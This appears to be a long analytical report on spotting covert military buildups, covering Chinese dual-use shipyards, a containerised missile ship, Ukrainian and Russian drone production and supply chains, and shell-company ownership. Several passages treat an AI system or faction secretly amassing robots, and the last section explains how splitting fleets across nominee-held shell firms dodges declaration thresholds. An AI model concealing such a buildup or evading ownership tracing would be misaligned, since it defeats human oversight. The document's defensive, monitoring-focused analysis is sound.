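The most quoted comparison of Chinese and American shipbuilding comes from a US Navy intelligence slide that circulated online in 2023. The War Zone's *Alarming Navy Intel Slide Warns Of China's 200 Times Greater Shipbuilding Capacity* reports that the slide puts China's capacity at about 23.25 million gross tons and the United States' at less than 100,000, a ratio of at least 232 to 1. Fox News' *Chinese shipbuilding capacity over 200 times greater than US, Navy intelligence says* reports that a Navy spokesperson confirmed the slide was authentic but cautioned that it drew on public sources and was not an in-depth analysis.

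The ratio is so large mainly because the United States builds hardly any merchant ships. It completed five large ones in 2024, while the China State Shipbuilding Corporation (CSSC), a single state-owned group, completed more than 250 (The Signal, 2025). If American yards could build another 100,000 tons of tankers, the ratio would fall by about half without any change in either navy.

Gross tonnage measures a ship's internal volume, so an empty cargo hold counts as much as the same space filled with radar equipment and missiles. Funaiole and colleagues cite unofficial estimates that China's third aircraft carrier cost $6–8 billion, while a new supertanker costs $130–140 million. The carrier therefore cost roughly 40 to 60 times as much. By one estimate, a carrier gives a shipyard as much work as ten supertankers or bulk carriers.

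The gap is far smaller for warships alone. Ruitenberg (2026), in *China built more than twice naval tonnage of US in 2024-25*, reports that China built 636,208 tons of combat ships in 2024 and 2025 and the United States built 270,509 tons, according to figures compiled for the Euronaval trade show. The table lists these figures alongside other measures.

| Measure | China compared with the United States | Source |
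|---|---|---|
| Shipyard capacity, mostly for merchant ships | At least 232 times | The War Zone |
| Tonnage of combat ships built in 2024–25 | 2.4 times | Ruitenberg |
| Number of ships in the main battle fleet, 2022 | 1.2 times (351 against 294) | Funaiole and colleagues |
| Missile launch cells on surface warships, 2024 | Half | Funaiole and colleagues |

The last row is probably the most relevant to the first weeks of a war, and the first row matters more if the war lasts for years. Even the launch cell comparison in the last row is changing quickly, since China had only a quarter as many cells as the United States in 2019.

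Spending is another possible measure. In December 2026, CBS News' *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says* reported a Washington consultancy's finding that China now spends more on military equipment each year than the United States. Such estimates depend on what analysts think Chinese weapons cost, a problem that also led the CIA to revise its Soviet figures.

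### How analysts classify the yards

*Ship Wars* sorts all 307 Chinese yards active between 2019 and 2024 by how closely they are tied to the armed forces. Funaiole and colleagues grouped the yards first by owner and then, for those owned by CSSC, by whether the yard was known to build warships. They used production and company data from the commercial platforms S&P Global and Datenna, along with Chinese-language sources and satellite images.

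| Tier | Owner | Yards | Share of China's commercial output | Share of the tier's output for foreign buyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | CSSC, known to build warships | 12 | 17% | 75% |
| 2 | CSSC, not known to build warships | 23 | 23% | 76% |
| 3 | Other state-owned firms | 46 | 24% | 58% |
| 4 | Private or foreign firms | 226 | 36% | 71% |

Elsewhere the study gives 41 yards in the third tier and 210 in the fourth, but only the table's counts add up to 307.

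The tiers sort shipyards mostly by ownership, which is a rough guide to what a yard makes. Funaiole and colleagues found no direct evidence of naval work at the Tier 2 yards, but they think these yards may still build modules for warships or lend staff to the yards that assemble them. Two of the Tier 2 yards are on Changxing Island in Shanghai, next to two of the country's main warship builders. If a yard built a section of a destroyer's hull under a shed roof, satellite images would not show it, and the yard's classification would stay the same.

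Complete ships are much easier to see. In a December 2024 image of Changxing, the analysts could label vessels as either commercial or belonging to the navy or coast guard. In a January 2025 image of the Longxue shipyards in Guangzhou, they needed a third label for vessels they could not identify. One object there was either a new type of submarine without the usual tower or a large underwater drone. Satellite imagery showed it within months at most, but the analysts could not tell what it was for.

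Counting ships one by one can also reveal naval growth that total tonnage would hide. Between 2019 and 2023, the four busiest Tier 1 yards launched at least 39 warships with a total displacement of more than 550,000 tons. They also built 19 million gross tons of merchant ships. Displacement and gross tonnage measure different things, but if the two figures are simply added, warships made up about 3 percent of the total. If naval output had doubled, ordinary swings in merchant orders could easily have hidden the change. Published order figures would not have shown it either, because they leave out warships (The Maritime Executive, *Chinese Shipyards Double Their New Order Volume in First Half of 2026*, 2026).

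The yards' finances are harder to track than their ships. CSSC got only 23 percent of its revenue from arms in 2023, compared with an average of 56 percent for major defense companies. Commercial sales probably pay for much of the upkeep and expansion of docks that the navy also uses. According to CSIS's *Murky Waters*, merchant orders keep the shared production lines busy in peacetime. CSSC can also move whole yards between commercial and military work. In 2016, part of the group transferred the assets of a large commercial yard in Qingdao to a subsidiary that builds submarines. Funaiole told Congress that the CSIS research had found "no practical way" to separate commercial from military activity at many leading yards, and that outsiders cannot trace individual revenue flows.

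Foreign orders therefore support the naval buildup, but they also let outsiders see some of it. Tier 1 yards built about 15 percent of the active fleet of Evergreen, a Taiwanese shipping company, and some of those yards also build ships for a possible invasion of Taiwan. Shipowners usually send staff to check on construction, so foreign civilians may spend months within sight of the naval docks. Shipowners also know when their ships are due, so a yard that suddenly switched its docks to warships would have to explain the delays to customers in several countries.

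### Civilian ships with military roles

An armed force can also use merchant ships directly. Since 2015, Chinese technical standards have required new ships for the country's own commercial fleet to meet certain military specifications. The standards cover roll-on/roll-off ships, which have ramps for loading cars and trucks, and can also carry tanks if their decks are strong enough. The Chinese military has refitted some of these ships and used them in amphibious exercises, in which troops practice landing from the sea.

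The published standards and the exercises revealed the ships' military role. But the standards apply so widely that a ship's compliance isn't evidence of a particular plan. Japan's navy had to pay shipowners extra for similar features in the 1930s, whereas under a general rule, builders have an ordinary legal reason to include them in every new ship.

Landing barges are easier to interpret. In the January 2025 image of Longxue, CSIS analysts saw a special-purpose barge with an extendable ramp, which they judged was probably for landing troops. The ramp is evidence of this because ordinary ports already have ramps and quays. A car ferry normally needs a port to unload, and a defender could block or destroy the ports. A fleet of ferries together with equipment for unloading without a port is therefore a stronger sign of invasion plans than ferries alone.

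The most striking case is the Zhong Da 79, a small coastal container ship. In late December 2025, photographs on Chinese social media showed its deck covered with missile launchers built into shipping containers. Naval News' *Container Ship Turned Missile Battery Spotted in China* reported at least 48 launch cells, a rapid-fire gun for shooting down missiles, decoy launchers and radars, and used satellite images to confirm that the ship was in Shanghai. The War Zone's *Chinese Cargo Ship Packed Full Of Modular Missile Launchers Emerges* reported 60 cells, two-thirds as many as on an early Arleigh Burke destroyer, one of the US Navy's main warships. Extra life rafts suggested a larger crew than a cargo ship needs. In *Chinese Q Ship*, the analyst H I Sutton compared the missile tubes with those on a Chinese destroyer and could read their serial numbers.

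The Maritime Executive's *China Has Turned a Small Container Feeder Into an Arsenal Ship* reports that the ship spent mid-April to mid-August in a small regional shipyard and then moored on the river near downtown Shanghai. Someone who wanted to hide it would probably not have left it there. It had been out of the yard for about four months when the photographs drew wide attention. It is unclear when the weapons went on board, and photographs cannot show whether they worked. Within about two weeks of the first pictures, new ones showed that most of the launchers were gone and the deck held a truck-mounted catapult for drones, according to The Maritime Executive's *Chinese Container Ship Gets Mobile Launch Track for Drone Fighters* (2026).

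Analysts can usually tell a warship from a freighter easily by its hull and fixed weapons. But if the weapons come in standard containers, the same ship can be a freighter one week and a missile ship the next. The launchers and radars need a clear view of the sky, so they have to be on deck when in use, but until then they could be stored in any warehouse.

### Latent naval power and its limits

Funaiole and colleagues argue that China's commercial yards would be a great advantage in a long war. Chinese leaders might expect to replace and repair ships much faster than the United States could, which might make them more willing to start a war or keep fighting after heavy losses. American yards already struggle in peacetime. A 2024 government audit found that fewer than 40 percent of US Navy ships finished maintenance on time.

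Repair is probably the most convincing part of this argument. Patching a damaged hull takes dry docks, cranes, steel and welders, all of which a merchant yard has. Civilian yards have also shown that they can expand quickly. Lloyd's List reports that mothballed private Chinese yards resumed production, and that one of them, Hengli, took orders for 20 bulk carriers in a single month.

The yards now plan a much larger expansion. MarineLink's *Global Shipyard Orderbook Up 13%, China Dominates* (2026) reports figures from the shipping association BIMCO in compensated gross tonnage, which adjusts a ship's size for the work needed to build it. Chinese yards delivered 22.7 million tons in 2025 and are due to deliver 44.0 million in 2028. Nearly doubling output in three years would be good evidence of how fast they can increase production of merchant ships.

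Observation of commercial shipyards would be much weaker evidence about warships. Funaiole concedes that commercial and naval ships are designed and built to substantially different requirements, and that building both may make individual yards less efficient. The Tier 3 yards lack workers with security clearance and some of the infrastructure for naval work. *Ship Wars* nevertheless expects that the government would face few obstacles in mobilizing them during a war. A yard that builds bulk carriers could presumably weld a destroyer's hull, much as a car-parts maker can forge a shell body, but it would depend on other factories for the ship's combat systems.

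Engines used to be one of the main limits on China's naval shipbuilding, but they look like a weaker limit than they were twenty years ago. Between 2001 and 2022, the Chinese navy received at least 528 diesel engines that Chinese factories had built under license from German and French companies. The licenses were legal because the engines also had civilian uses. China relied first on an American company for the gas turbines that drive its larger warships, and then on a Ukrainian one, whose design it copied. By 2018, the Pentagon judged that China was nearly self-sufficient in naval gas turbines. Chinese companies still look abroad for better ones, and in July 2024 the German government blocked the sale of a turbine business to a CSSC subsidiary.

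Problems with people and quality may be harder to fix, because more docks would not train a crew or make a corrupt supplier honest. The Department of War's annual report to Congress, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), notes that the Chinese military has not fought in decades. It links corruption in procurement to faulty lids on missile silos and possibly to the sinking of a new submarine at the pier. But corruption also makes it harder for commanders to assess their own navy, and the report mentions false reports to China's top military leaders.

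Those who doubt that the yards could quickly build a hidden navy can also point out that large warships take years to finish. China launched its third carrier, the Fujian, in June 2022 but did not begin sea trials until May 2024, and anyone with satellite images could watch the ship in the meantime. The Pentagon expects China to aim for six more carriers by 2035, and foreign governments should have years of warning of each one.

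The Zhong Da 79 is a problem for this argument, because its hull already existed and the visible work took months at most. However, arming 100 such ships with 60 missiles each would take 6,000 missiles, plus radars and trained crews. Missile factory output would then be a better guide to China's strength than the number of container ships.

A full order book can both limit a naval surge and hide preparations for one. MarineLink reports that Chinese yards hold orders equal to 4.2 years of work at their highest recent output, so naval work would have to displace commercial customers. Late deliveries could be a sign of this, but yards trying to double their output will often deliver late anyway. The orders also give CSSC a good commercial reason for every new dock. It is spending $2.6 billion to move one of its shipyards to Changxing and $2.3 billion to expand Longxue. Both projects will also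 serve the navy, and nobody can tell from a photograph how much of the new space the navy has asked for.

### From ships to robots

Outsiders have been good at counting Chinese warships because the ships are large and few, take years to build and spend much of that time outdoors. The four busiest naval yards launched about eight a year between 2019 and 2023, so a small team could keep a file on each ship. Chinese openness contributed little to this success. The counts also didn't depend on commercial shipbuilding staying steady, because a destroyer would still look different from a tanker even if merchant output had tripled.

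Observers have more trouble judging how fast production could rise in a war, because no one has seen Chinese yards attempt it. Even a closely watched peacetime program can grow faster than forecast. In 2020, the Pentagon expected China's stockpile of nuclear warheads, then in the low 200s, to double within a decade. By 2024, the stockpile was in the low 600s. The shipbuilding ratios of 232 and 2.4 are so far apart partly because neither measures wartime production of warships, for which there is no good figure.

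Intentions are even harder to determine. According to the Pentagon's latest report, China expects to be able to win a war over Taiwan by the end of 2027, but it could meet that readiness goal without deciding to attack. The ferries, barges and new docks are consistent with an invasion plan, an attempt to frighten Taiwan into negotiating, or both.

Robots lack most of the features that make ships easy to count. They are small and numerous, they can leave the factory in ordinary trucks, and analysts would not have two years to watch each one being finished outdoors. Analysts could still sort robot factories into tiers by owner, known military customers and foreign orders, as CSIS did with shipyards. That would help most against a state that builds openly through its own companies. A private plant that a faction had bought through intermediaries would probably fall in the lowest tier, among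 hundreds of harmless firms.

The container ship resembles robots more closely than the destroyer does, because it too could do civilian work until someone added weapons. Observers recognized the Zhong Da 79 as an armed ship because its weapons were on deck in the middle of a large city. They would have had no reason to look at it if the launchers had stayed in storage.

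## Battlefield evidence from commercial drones and robots in the Russia–Ukraine war

Small drones are the clearest recent case of a consumer technology turning into threatening military capacity. Ukrainians began using them to drop explosives in 2015, and within about three years of Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, armed drones had become the main weapon at the front. The Zhong Da 79, an ordinary cargo ship, was similarly converted when missile launchers were put on its deck.

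### A weapon made largely of hobby parts

A first-person-view (FPV) drone is a small, agile aircraft flown through a headset that shows live video from its camera. Hobbyists race these drones. The military version usually carries an explosive and destroys itself when it hits its target. Just Security, a law and policy forum, puts the price at $300 to $400 each. *Ukraine's Defense Tech Industry* (Savchii and Schönborn, 2026) puts it at about $500, or $1,000 with a thermal camera.

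Nearly all the parts have civilian uses, the warhead being the obvious exception. Scooters and pumps use the same kind of motor, and electric cars use the same kind of battery cell. Early in the war, the cameras and flight controllers (circuit boards that keep the aircraft stable) came mostly from Chinese hobby suppliers, and the controllers often failed in combat. Larger bomber drones, which can drop explosives and return, are close copies of farm drones. Tollast (2025), in *Drones*, traces their motors to a Shenzhen company that made them rugged enough for farm work in wet weather.

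*Game of drones* (2025), from the Warsaw think tank OSW, cites an estimate that drones of all kinds cause 70–80 percent of Russian casualties, killed and wounded. *Results of Ukraine's Defense Industry in 2025* (2026), from Ukraine's National Security and Defense Council, attributes 60 percent of Russian losses to FPV drones alone. Ukraine has a stake in these numbers, and drone hits are easier to record than artillery hits because drones film their own attacks.

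Most individual drone attacks fail. Savchii and Schönborn put the hit rate at 20–50 percent, depending on the pilot's experience, and OSW cites an estimate that jamming neutralized up to 75 percent of all drones in 2024. This high failure rate is partly why each side wants millions of drones.

### How many drones each side makes

Savchii and Schönborn estimate that Ukraine made 2,000 drones of all kinds in 2022, 600,000 in 2023, 2.2 million in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. Other counts are mostly higher. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026* (2026) gives 800,000 for 2023, and Vision of Humanity gives nearly five million for 2025.

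Estimates for 2026 disagree more. In January, a deputy defense minister announced a plan for 7 million drones. *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year* (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026) reports that by July President Zelensky was claiming 10 million a year and aiming for 20 million. TechRadar reports a forecast of only 5 or 6 million. In late November, RBC-Ukraine's *Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів* estimated the year's output of FPV drones alone at 8–9 million.

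These figures can't all be right, since FPV drones cannot outnumber drones of all kinds. Some of the confusion probably comes from mixing up output and capacity. Snake Island Institute's *Building the Arsenal*, a Ukrainian study of drone suppliers, had already reported a capacity of up to 10 million a year in 2025, when output was about half that. Zelensky may have been describing what the factories could make with enough money.

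Headlines can also misreport drone production. *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (Powers, 2026) reports a ministry statement about deliveries to its procurement agency, not production. Deliveries were almost 3.7 times those of the same period in 2025, an increase of about 270 percent. Deliveries can also rise without any growth in production if the agency buys a larger share of the output.

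Estimates of Russian drone production come mostly from Ukrainian intelligence. For the early years there is little beyond Tollast's figure for the two armies' combined use, which grew from tens of thousands of drones a month in 2022 to hundreds of thousands in 2024. In June 2025, a Ukrainian intelligence spokesman said Russia planned to make 2 million FPV drones that year, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Russia plans to produce 2 million FPV drones in 2025*. In April 2026, Ukraine's General Staff said Russia would make more than 7 million that year, 3 million more than in 2025, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Russia plans millions of FPV drones this year* (2026). That implies about 4 million in 2025, so Russia may have doubled its plan or Ukraine may have revised its estimate.

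| Year | Ukraine, drones of all kinds | Ukraine, FPV drones | Russia, FPV drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2,000–5,000 | Up to 5,000 | No figure |
| 2023 | 600,000–800,000 | No figure | No figure |
| 2024 | 2.2 million | 1.2–2 million | No figure |
| 2025 | 4–5 million | About 3 million | 2–4 million |
| 2026 | 5–10 million | 8–9 million | About 7 million planned |

Estimates of Ukrainian FPV drones in 2024 again vary because some count drones produced and others count drones delivered. Georgetown Security Studies Review reports that Ukraine produced more than two million. The defense minister's numbers in the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine on track to receive total of 3 million FPV drones* imply that the army received about 1.2 million.

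RBC-Ukraine's *Up to 9 million drones* reports a similar estimate from the EU's defense commissioner, who put Russian drone use in 2026 at 7–9 million, but both estimates may rest on the same intelligence. The table leaves out Russia's long-range attack drones and decoys. NV's *Russia's missile stockpile steady at pre-autumn levels despite wave of strikes* reports a Ukrainian estimate that Russia makes 10,000 drones a month to wear down air defenses.

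By Savchii and Schönborn's figures, Ukrainian drone output doubled about every nine months between 2023 and 2025. That is as fast as growth in some of Binder's models of an automated economy, but people assembled these drones. The industry could grow this fast because China already made the parts in enormous numbers. A defender therefore could not treat such growth in one industry as evidence that AI was running the factories.

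### From home workshops to factories

In 2022, Ukraine mostly bought its drones ready-made. Snake Island Institute estimates that Ukraine imported 530,000 and made 3,000–5,000, so about 99 percent were Chinese. The import figure is uncertain, partly because Ukrainian trade statistics had no separate category for drones until 2023. Volunteers raised money for the army's drone units, and many began assembling drones at home.

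Small drone workshops multiplied in Ukraine in 2023. Parliament waived taxes and duties on imported drones and parts, and the government gave grants to startups. Cities could return 10 to 100 percent of locally collected income tax to the military units registered there, which spent it directly with small manufacturers. The estimated number of drone makers rose from seven in 2022 to 87 in 2023 and more than 500 in 2024. Domestic production overtook imports within the first year of this expansion.

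Direct sales let soldiers tell the makers what to change, but also left the drone forces with more than 250 models of very uneven quality. Around the start of 2024, the government redirected the income tax to the central budget. In December 2024, it began requiring makers to certify their drones. When the defense ministry opened an online ordering system for FPV drones in June 2025, it admitted only a dozen or so manufacturers. In February 2026, Savchii and Schönborn wrote that drone making was no longer a "garage shop" industry. Firms that predated the invasion had increased their workforce more than 25-fold.

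The import phase lasted about a year and the workshop phase another year. Consolidation has taken at least two years and is still incomplete. In October 2025, OSW described centralized production as only a plan. The National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine counts more than 160 makers of FPV drones, ranging from large factories to small specialist firms.

Some established civilian makers of plastic and aluminum goods also added drone frames to their product lines, a far smaller change than Ford's move from cars to bombers. Once the industry existed, it could add a new weapon quickly. According to UNITED24 Media, Zelensky set a production target in July 2025 for interceptors, small drones that destroy other drones. Just Security reports that Ukrainian firms were making up to 1,000 a day by early 2026.

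Company records would have been a poor guide to who was making the drones. Savchii and Schönborn report that in 2024 the manufacturer TAF Industries had $130 million in revenue and 71 employees, while Ukrspecsystems, another manufacturer, had slightly less revenue and 1,075 employees. TAF presumably paid other firms or people to do much of the work, so an analyst who judged its size by its number of employees would have badly underestimated it.

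Dispersed production also made it harder for Russia to destroy the industry from the air. Russia had satellites and spies, knew that Ukraine was making drones, and badly wanted to hit the factories, yet Ukrainian output grew more than sixfold between 2023 and 2025. Russia may have found many workshops and decided they were not worth a missile, but this is still fairly good evidence that many small assembly sites can survive a determined search.

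### Chinese parts and export controls

Both armies depend on the same Chinese suppliers. Amoah, Bazilian and colleagues write in *The Drone Supply Chain War* (2025) that nearly every unmanned system on either side contains Chinese parts or materials. DroneXL's *China vs. Ukraine* (2026), which summarizes a Financial Times investigation, describes suppliers who schedule factory visits so that Russian and Ukrainian buyers never meet.

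The first restriction came in April 2022, when DJI, the largest maker of consumer drones, stopped direct sales to Russia and Ukraine. China's government restricted exports of drones heavier than 7 kilograms in June 2023 and began requiring licenses for some engines, thermal cameras and radio equipment that September. In September 2024, it extended the controls to flight controllers, frames, motors, radio modules and cameras, according to CSIS's *Why China's UAV Supply Chain Restrictions Weaken Ukraine's Negotiating Power*. Another round in October 2025 covered rare earths, according to FDD's *China is a Key Factor in Ukraine's Surging Drone Industry* (2025). Drone motors need magnets made from these metals. RFE/RL reports that Chinese producers also reduced or stopped some shipments of motors, batteries and flight controllers to the United States and Europe.

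The controls made drones slower and more expensive to build, but they did not stop production. Some parts tripled in price, and 40 percent of the 30 manufacturers that the Snake Island Institute surveyed reported delays from China. Ukrainian output still nearly doubled in 2025. Buyers went through intermediaries in countries such as Poland, Vietnam and the United Arab Emirates, which one manufacturer said added only 1–2 percent to the price. CSIS reports that Ukraine bought 60 percent of DJI's output of Mavic quadcopters in 2023, the year after DJI supposedly stopped selling to it.

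Ukraine has replaced the simplest imported parts first. Savchii and Schönborn estimate that 85 percent of the frames in its unmanned systems are Ukrainian, compared with 25 percent of the flight electronics and 12 percent of the motors. Even these figures overstate the industry's self-sufficiency, because "local" parts are often assembled in Ukraine from imported pieces, according to Militarnyi, a Ukrainian military news site.

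### What trade data revealed

Ukraine's recorded imports of drone components rose from $17.6 million in 2023 to $135 million in 2024. An analyst would almost certainly have noticed the increase but might have misjudged its size. Spread over 2.2 million drones, $135 million is about $62 each, which seems far too little for aircraft that cost at least $300 and consisted largely of foreign parts. Many of the parts probably entered the country under other headings, such as ordinary motors and batteries.

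The recorded origin of parts could also be misleading. China's recorded share of Ukraine's drone component imports, by value, fell from nearly 90 percent in early 2024 to about 38 percent in the first half of 2025, when most of the rest came from the European Union. Yet 29 of the 30 surveyed manufacturers still bought parts from China. Some had certainly found new suppliers, but part of the decline may be Chinese goods that were no longer recorded as Chinese after passing through Europe. Polish drone exports to Ukraine more than tripled in 2024, to €482 million.

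For Russia, Euromaidan Press' *WSJ* (2025) describes documents showing that a single Shenzhen company supplied more than 3.3 million small motors in 2024, enough for about 825,000 drones at four motors each. The motors could also have gone into scooters or pumps, but their final recipient, a Moscow firm called Rustakt, linked them to weapons because Ukrainian intelligence had identified it as a drone maker. The documents combined customs data with company records and classified intelligence. Customs data alone would not have shown what the motors were for.

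UNITED24 Media reports that Rustakt imported nearly $294 million of Chinese goods between July 2023 and February 2025, apparently including supplies for other drone makers. The European Union did not sanction the company until December 2024, so a search limited to sanctioned companies would have missed most of this trade while it was happening. A Reuters investigation cited by Snake Island Institute also found Chinese drone engines entering Russia falsely labeled as "cooling units."

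Imports can fall while a buildup accelerates. The head of the Ukrainian manufacturer Vyriy found that he could suddenly order motors from a Chinese factory with almost no wait. When he asked why, the supplier explained that its large Russian customer had bought production lines and moved them to Russia. Customs records alone would have shown motor shipments to Russia stopping just as Russia became better able to make drones.

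The London think tank IISS (2025) explains how investigators can use debris from missiles and drones to trace the origin of their components. This helps governments find suppliers during a war, but a defender who needs a crashed drone to begin the search gets no warning before the first attack.

### Ground robots

Ukraine's production of ground robots is also growing, but at a much smaller scale than its production of drones. Savchii and Schönborn estimate that it produced no ground robots in 2022, 100 in 2023, 1,000 in 2024 and 15,000 in 2025. The Kyiv School of Economics, cited in Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's top defense market segments more than doubled to $6.8 Billion*, found growth of 488 percent in 2025. That is roughly a sixfold increase, compared with fifteenfold in Savchii and Schönborn's estimates, and the difference may be because the school measured sales in dollars. Nobody seems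 to have published a reliable total for 2026 yet.

About 90 percent of the ground robots deployed in 2025 carried supplies or evacuated people. Others laid or cleared mines, did engineering work or carried guns. Urbanski expected roughly this division of labor.

There appears to be no count of how many of these robots are adapted civilian vehicles. Snake Island Institute describes locally built chassis, steel plating adapted from civilian industry, and imported motors and radio parts. Most of the robots therefore appear to be new designs built from civilian parts, unlike the bomber drones that began as farm machines. At $20,000–$30,000 each, they cost far more than an FPV drone but about a twentieth as much as Western military models.

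The war has produced hardly any evidence about walking robots. Savchii and Schönborn mention them among the designs in use but give no numbers or results. Vision of Humanity says China trains robots for combat in dedicated centers but gives no examples of walking robots used in battle.

### What an observer could have seen beforehand

By 2021, DJI and other Chinese companies were selling small drones worldwide, and soldiers in eastern Ukraine had already shown that such drones could drop grenades. An observer could reasonably have concluded that civilian drones had military potential, but could not have learned from sales figures who would use it or when. An inspector visiting every drone maker in Ukraine in January 2022 would have found an industry making a few thousand aircraft a year.

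The National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine says FPV drones appeared on the battlefield in 2023 because the army was short of artillery shells. A military need therefore determined the timing, and someone watching shell stocks might have had a better chance of predicting the change. Tracking the drone market more closely would not have helped much.

Supplies that hobbyists don't need are more telling, most obviously explosives. Romanenko (2026), in *Russia deploying additional forces to counter Ukrainian UAVs*, reports a Ukrainian intelligence estimate that Russia planned to make 7.3 million FPV drones in 2026, along with 7.8 million warheads for drones of various types. If each warhead held 1 kilogram of explosive, the total would be 7,800 metric tons, enough to fill nearly eight months of artillery shells at the American target of 100,000 a month. That much explosive would be hard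 to hide, but a small force would need far too little to stand out.

Control links can also reveal a military purpose. Both armies modified drones to resist jamming, and in the summer of 2024 Russia began using drones controlled through a long fiber-optic cable. About 90 percent of the fiber available to Ukrainian makers comes from China. An order for fiber could be for a telephone network, but an order for thousands of spools designed to unwind behind a drone would be hard to explain as civilian.

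To use drones, an army needs practiced pilots and units to put them in. Ukraine formed its first drone assault companies in early 2023 and created a separate branch of the armed forces for unmanned systems in June 2024. It allocated about $18.5 billion from its 2025 budget to domestic drones. Individual orders were less visible. In 2024, the government signed drone contracts worth 114 billion hryvnias, but only about 14 percent of that went through public tenders, and the rest was secret.

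Ukraine's army adopted FPV drones when it was already fighting, so Ukraine's experience doesn't show how much warning these signs would give before a war. The signs might also be weaker in an AI-driven buildup. Drones that fly themselves need no trained pilots and may need no unusual radios, and Vision of Humanity reports that Russia has already fielded fully autonomous combat drones. A faction or an AI system would also have no defense budget for outsiders to examine.

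A supplier's plans can reveal a military buildup years in advance. *Russia's secret drone math* (Vivdych, 2026) describes a carbon-fiber plant in Tatarstan that could increase Russia's production of long-range attack drones by 78 percent by 2029. The plant could supply material for another 28,000 drone bodies a year. The evidence came from leaked documents of Rosatom, the Russian state nuclear company. A satellite image of the plant would have proved little, because carbon fiber has many civilian uses.

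Neither side tried to disguise its drone program as civilian growth. Ukraine concealed workshops and contracts, but it advertised its total output to attract foreign money and perhaps to deter Russia. Anyone building drones in secret would have had to do without the public fundraising, tax breaks and constant advice from soldiers that helped the industry grow. They would also have had trouble learning whether their drones worked without the steady supply of real targets that a war provides.

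Ukraine still needs artillery and anti-tank missiles alongside its drones to stop breakthroughs. OSW attributes part of the drones' success to a front more than 1,200 kilometers long, where fortifications and minefields force Russian soldiers to move in small groups. Tollast notes that the British Army received only 3,000 FPV drones in August 2025, which would last several days at the rate Ukraine loses them. An isolated faction with a warehouse full of drones could not fight a war like this for long.

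A dangerous military buildup might not need an economic boom to hide it. In 2025, in an operation called Spiderweb, Ukraine used FPV drones to attack Russian strategic aircraft deep inside Russia. Such drones have short ranges, so they must already have been near the airfields when the attack began, and Russian security services had failed to find them. Ukraine produced an average of about 11,000 drones a day that year, so an error of 1 percent in the annual count would be enough to hide about 40,000 drones.

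## Ownership records, shell-company experiments and firms run by AI

To learn how many of a country's drones or robots one person could command, a defender has to find out who controls the firms that own them. Even an exact count of the machines would not show this.

Suppose a government requires every firm with more than 1,000 robots to declare them and admit inspectors. Someone who wants 9,000 robots sets up ten warehouse firms with 900 robots each. The firms have different names, directors and customers, and all of them do real warehouse work. The combined fleet is nine times the threshold, but none of the firms has to declare anything.

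The government could add up all the robots that have the same *beneficial owner*, the person who ultimately controls or profits from a company, whatever name is on the register. But it would first have to identify that person, who might hire *nominees* to lend their names as directors or shareholders and follow instructions. Each warehouse firm could also belong to a holding company abroad, owned by another company in a third country, whose shares a trustee holds. An investigator would have to follow every link, and the search could end if anyone along the chain refused to cooperate.

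If each firm has three such links and the investigator has a 50 percent chance of tracing each one, the chance of getting from a given firm to its owner is 12.5 percent. With ten firms and independent chains, the investigator has about a 36 percent chance of reaching the owner through at least two of them, which is enough to expose the connection. If the chance per link is 80 percent, that rises to 99 percent. Splitting the fleet gets it under the threshold but gives the investigator more places to start. The owner could run all ten chains through one discreet trustee, who could block them all by refusing to cooperate, but a leak from that trustee would expose every firm.

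These figures are for an investigator who already suspects these ten firms. In a boom, picking them out from thousands of new warehouse firms might be the hardest part.

### Asking for a company without giving a name

International standards require anyone who sets up companies for customers to identify them. Most governments put this into law fairly quickly, but Findley, Nielson and Sharman argue in *Global Shell Games* that compliance depends mainly on incorporation firms, which register companies for a fee.

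The three political scientists tested these firms by posing as customers. They sent more than 7,000 emails to over 3,700 firms in about 180 countries. In each email, a fictitious consultant asked to set up a company with as much confidentiality as possible and asked what documents the firm would need. The researchers were trying to get a *shell company* (one with no real business of its own) whose owner nobody could trace.

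The researchers varied the emails at random, so differences in the replies should reflect the wording. In *Anonymous shell companies*, Allred, Findley and colleagues analyze the replies of 1,639 firms in 176 countries to four versions of the email. One mentioned international law, one the threat of penalties, one the norms of appropriate behavior, and the fourth, a placebo, none of these. Other emails in the project tested whether firms reacted to risk. Some came from a consultant whose nationality and work suggested corruption or terrorist financing.

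Across the project, about 48 percent of the replies did not ask for proper identification, such as a certified copy of a passport, and 22 percent asked for no identity documents at all. Firms in the rich countries of the OECD complied significantly less often than those in developing countries or tax havens. Rich countries had spent years pressing tax havens to enforce the standards, which may be why tax-haven firms were stricter. Those firms also responded to reminders about international law, which often had little effect elsewhere. *Global Shell Games* concludes that threatening penalties can backfire.

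At those rates, if five firms replied, there would be about a 96 percent chance that at least one had not asked for proper identification. Sending a few hundred emails costs almost nothing, so the laxest firm's standards matter more to a patient builder than the average firm's.

However, the experiment measured only firms' email replies, and the researchers did not go on to buy the companies. A firm that did not ask for identification in its first reply might have done so before taking payment. The emails were also sent before most ownership registers existed. To rent a warehouse and fill it with robots, a shell company would normally also need a bank account, and banks have their own duties to identify customers.

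### Registers of beneficial owners

The U.S. Corporate Transparency Act was supposed to make most small companies report their owners to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). In March 2025, the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States. The Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026) announced in August that the exemption was permanent and that FinCEN would delete what Americans had already reported. According to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies*, some foreign companies that register to do business in a state must still report, but they can leave out any American owners.

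Ten warehouse firms formed in Delaware would therefore not have to report their owners to FinCEN. This may change again. The law firm Butler Snow doubts that the rule necessarily ends the act for domestic companies. But a later government that wanted the information would have to collect it from the beginning.

European firms still have to report their owners, but who may see the reports is disputed. The European Union's *Central beneficial ownership registers* (2024) requires each member state to keep a central register, which also covers nominee arrangements. A 2018 directive gave the general public access. The EU's Court of Justice struck down that access in November 2022 as a violation of privacy, according to Transparency International EU's *EU legislative framework on beneficial ownership* (2026).

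Under the directive that followed in 2024, a member of the public who wants to see ownership records must show a legitimate interest in fighting money laundering, the crimes behind it or terrorist financing. Transparency International's *Countdown to new EU beneficial ownership rules* explains that journalists, campaigners and academics who work on these subjects qualify automatically and should get general access, without applying separately for each company.

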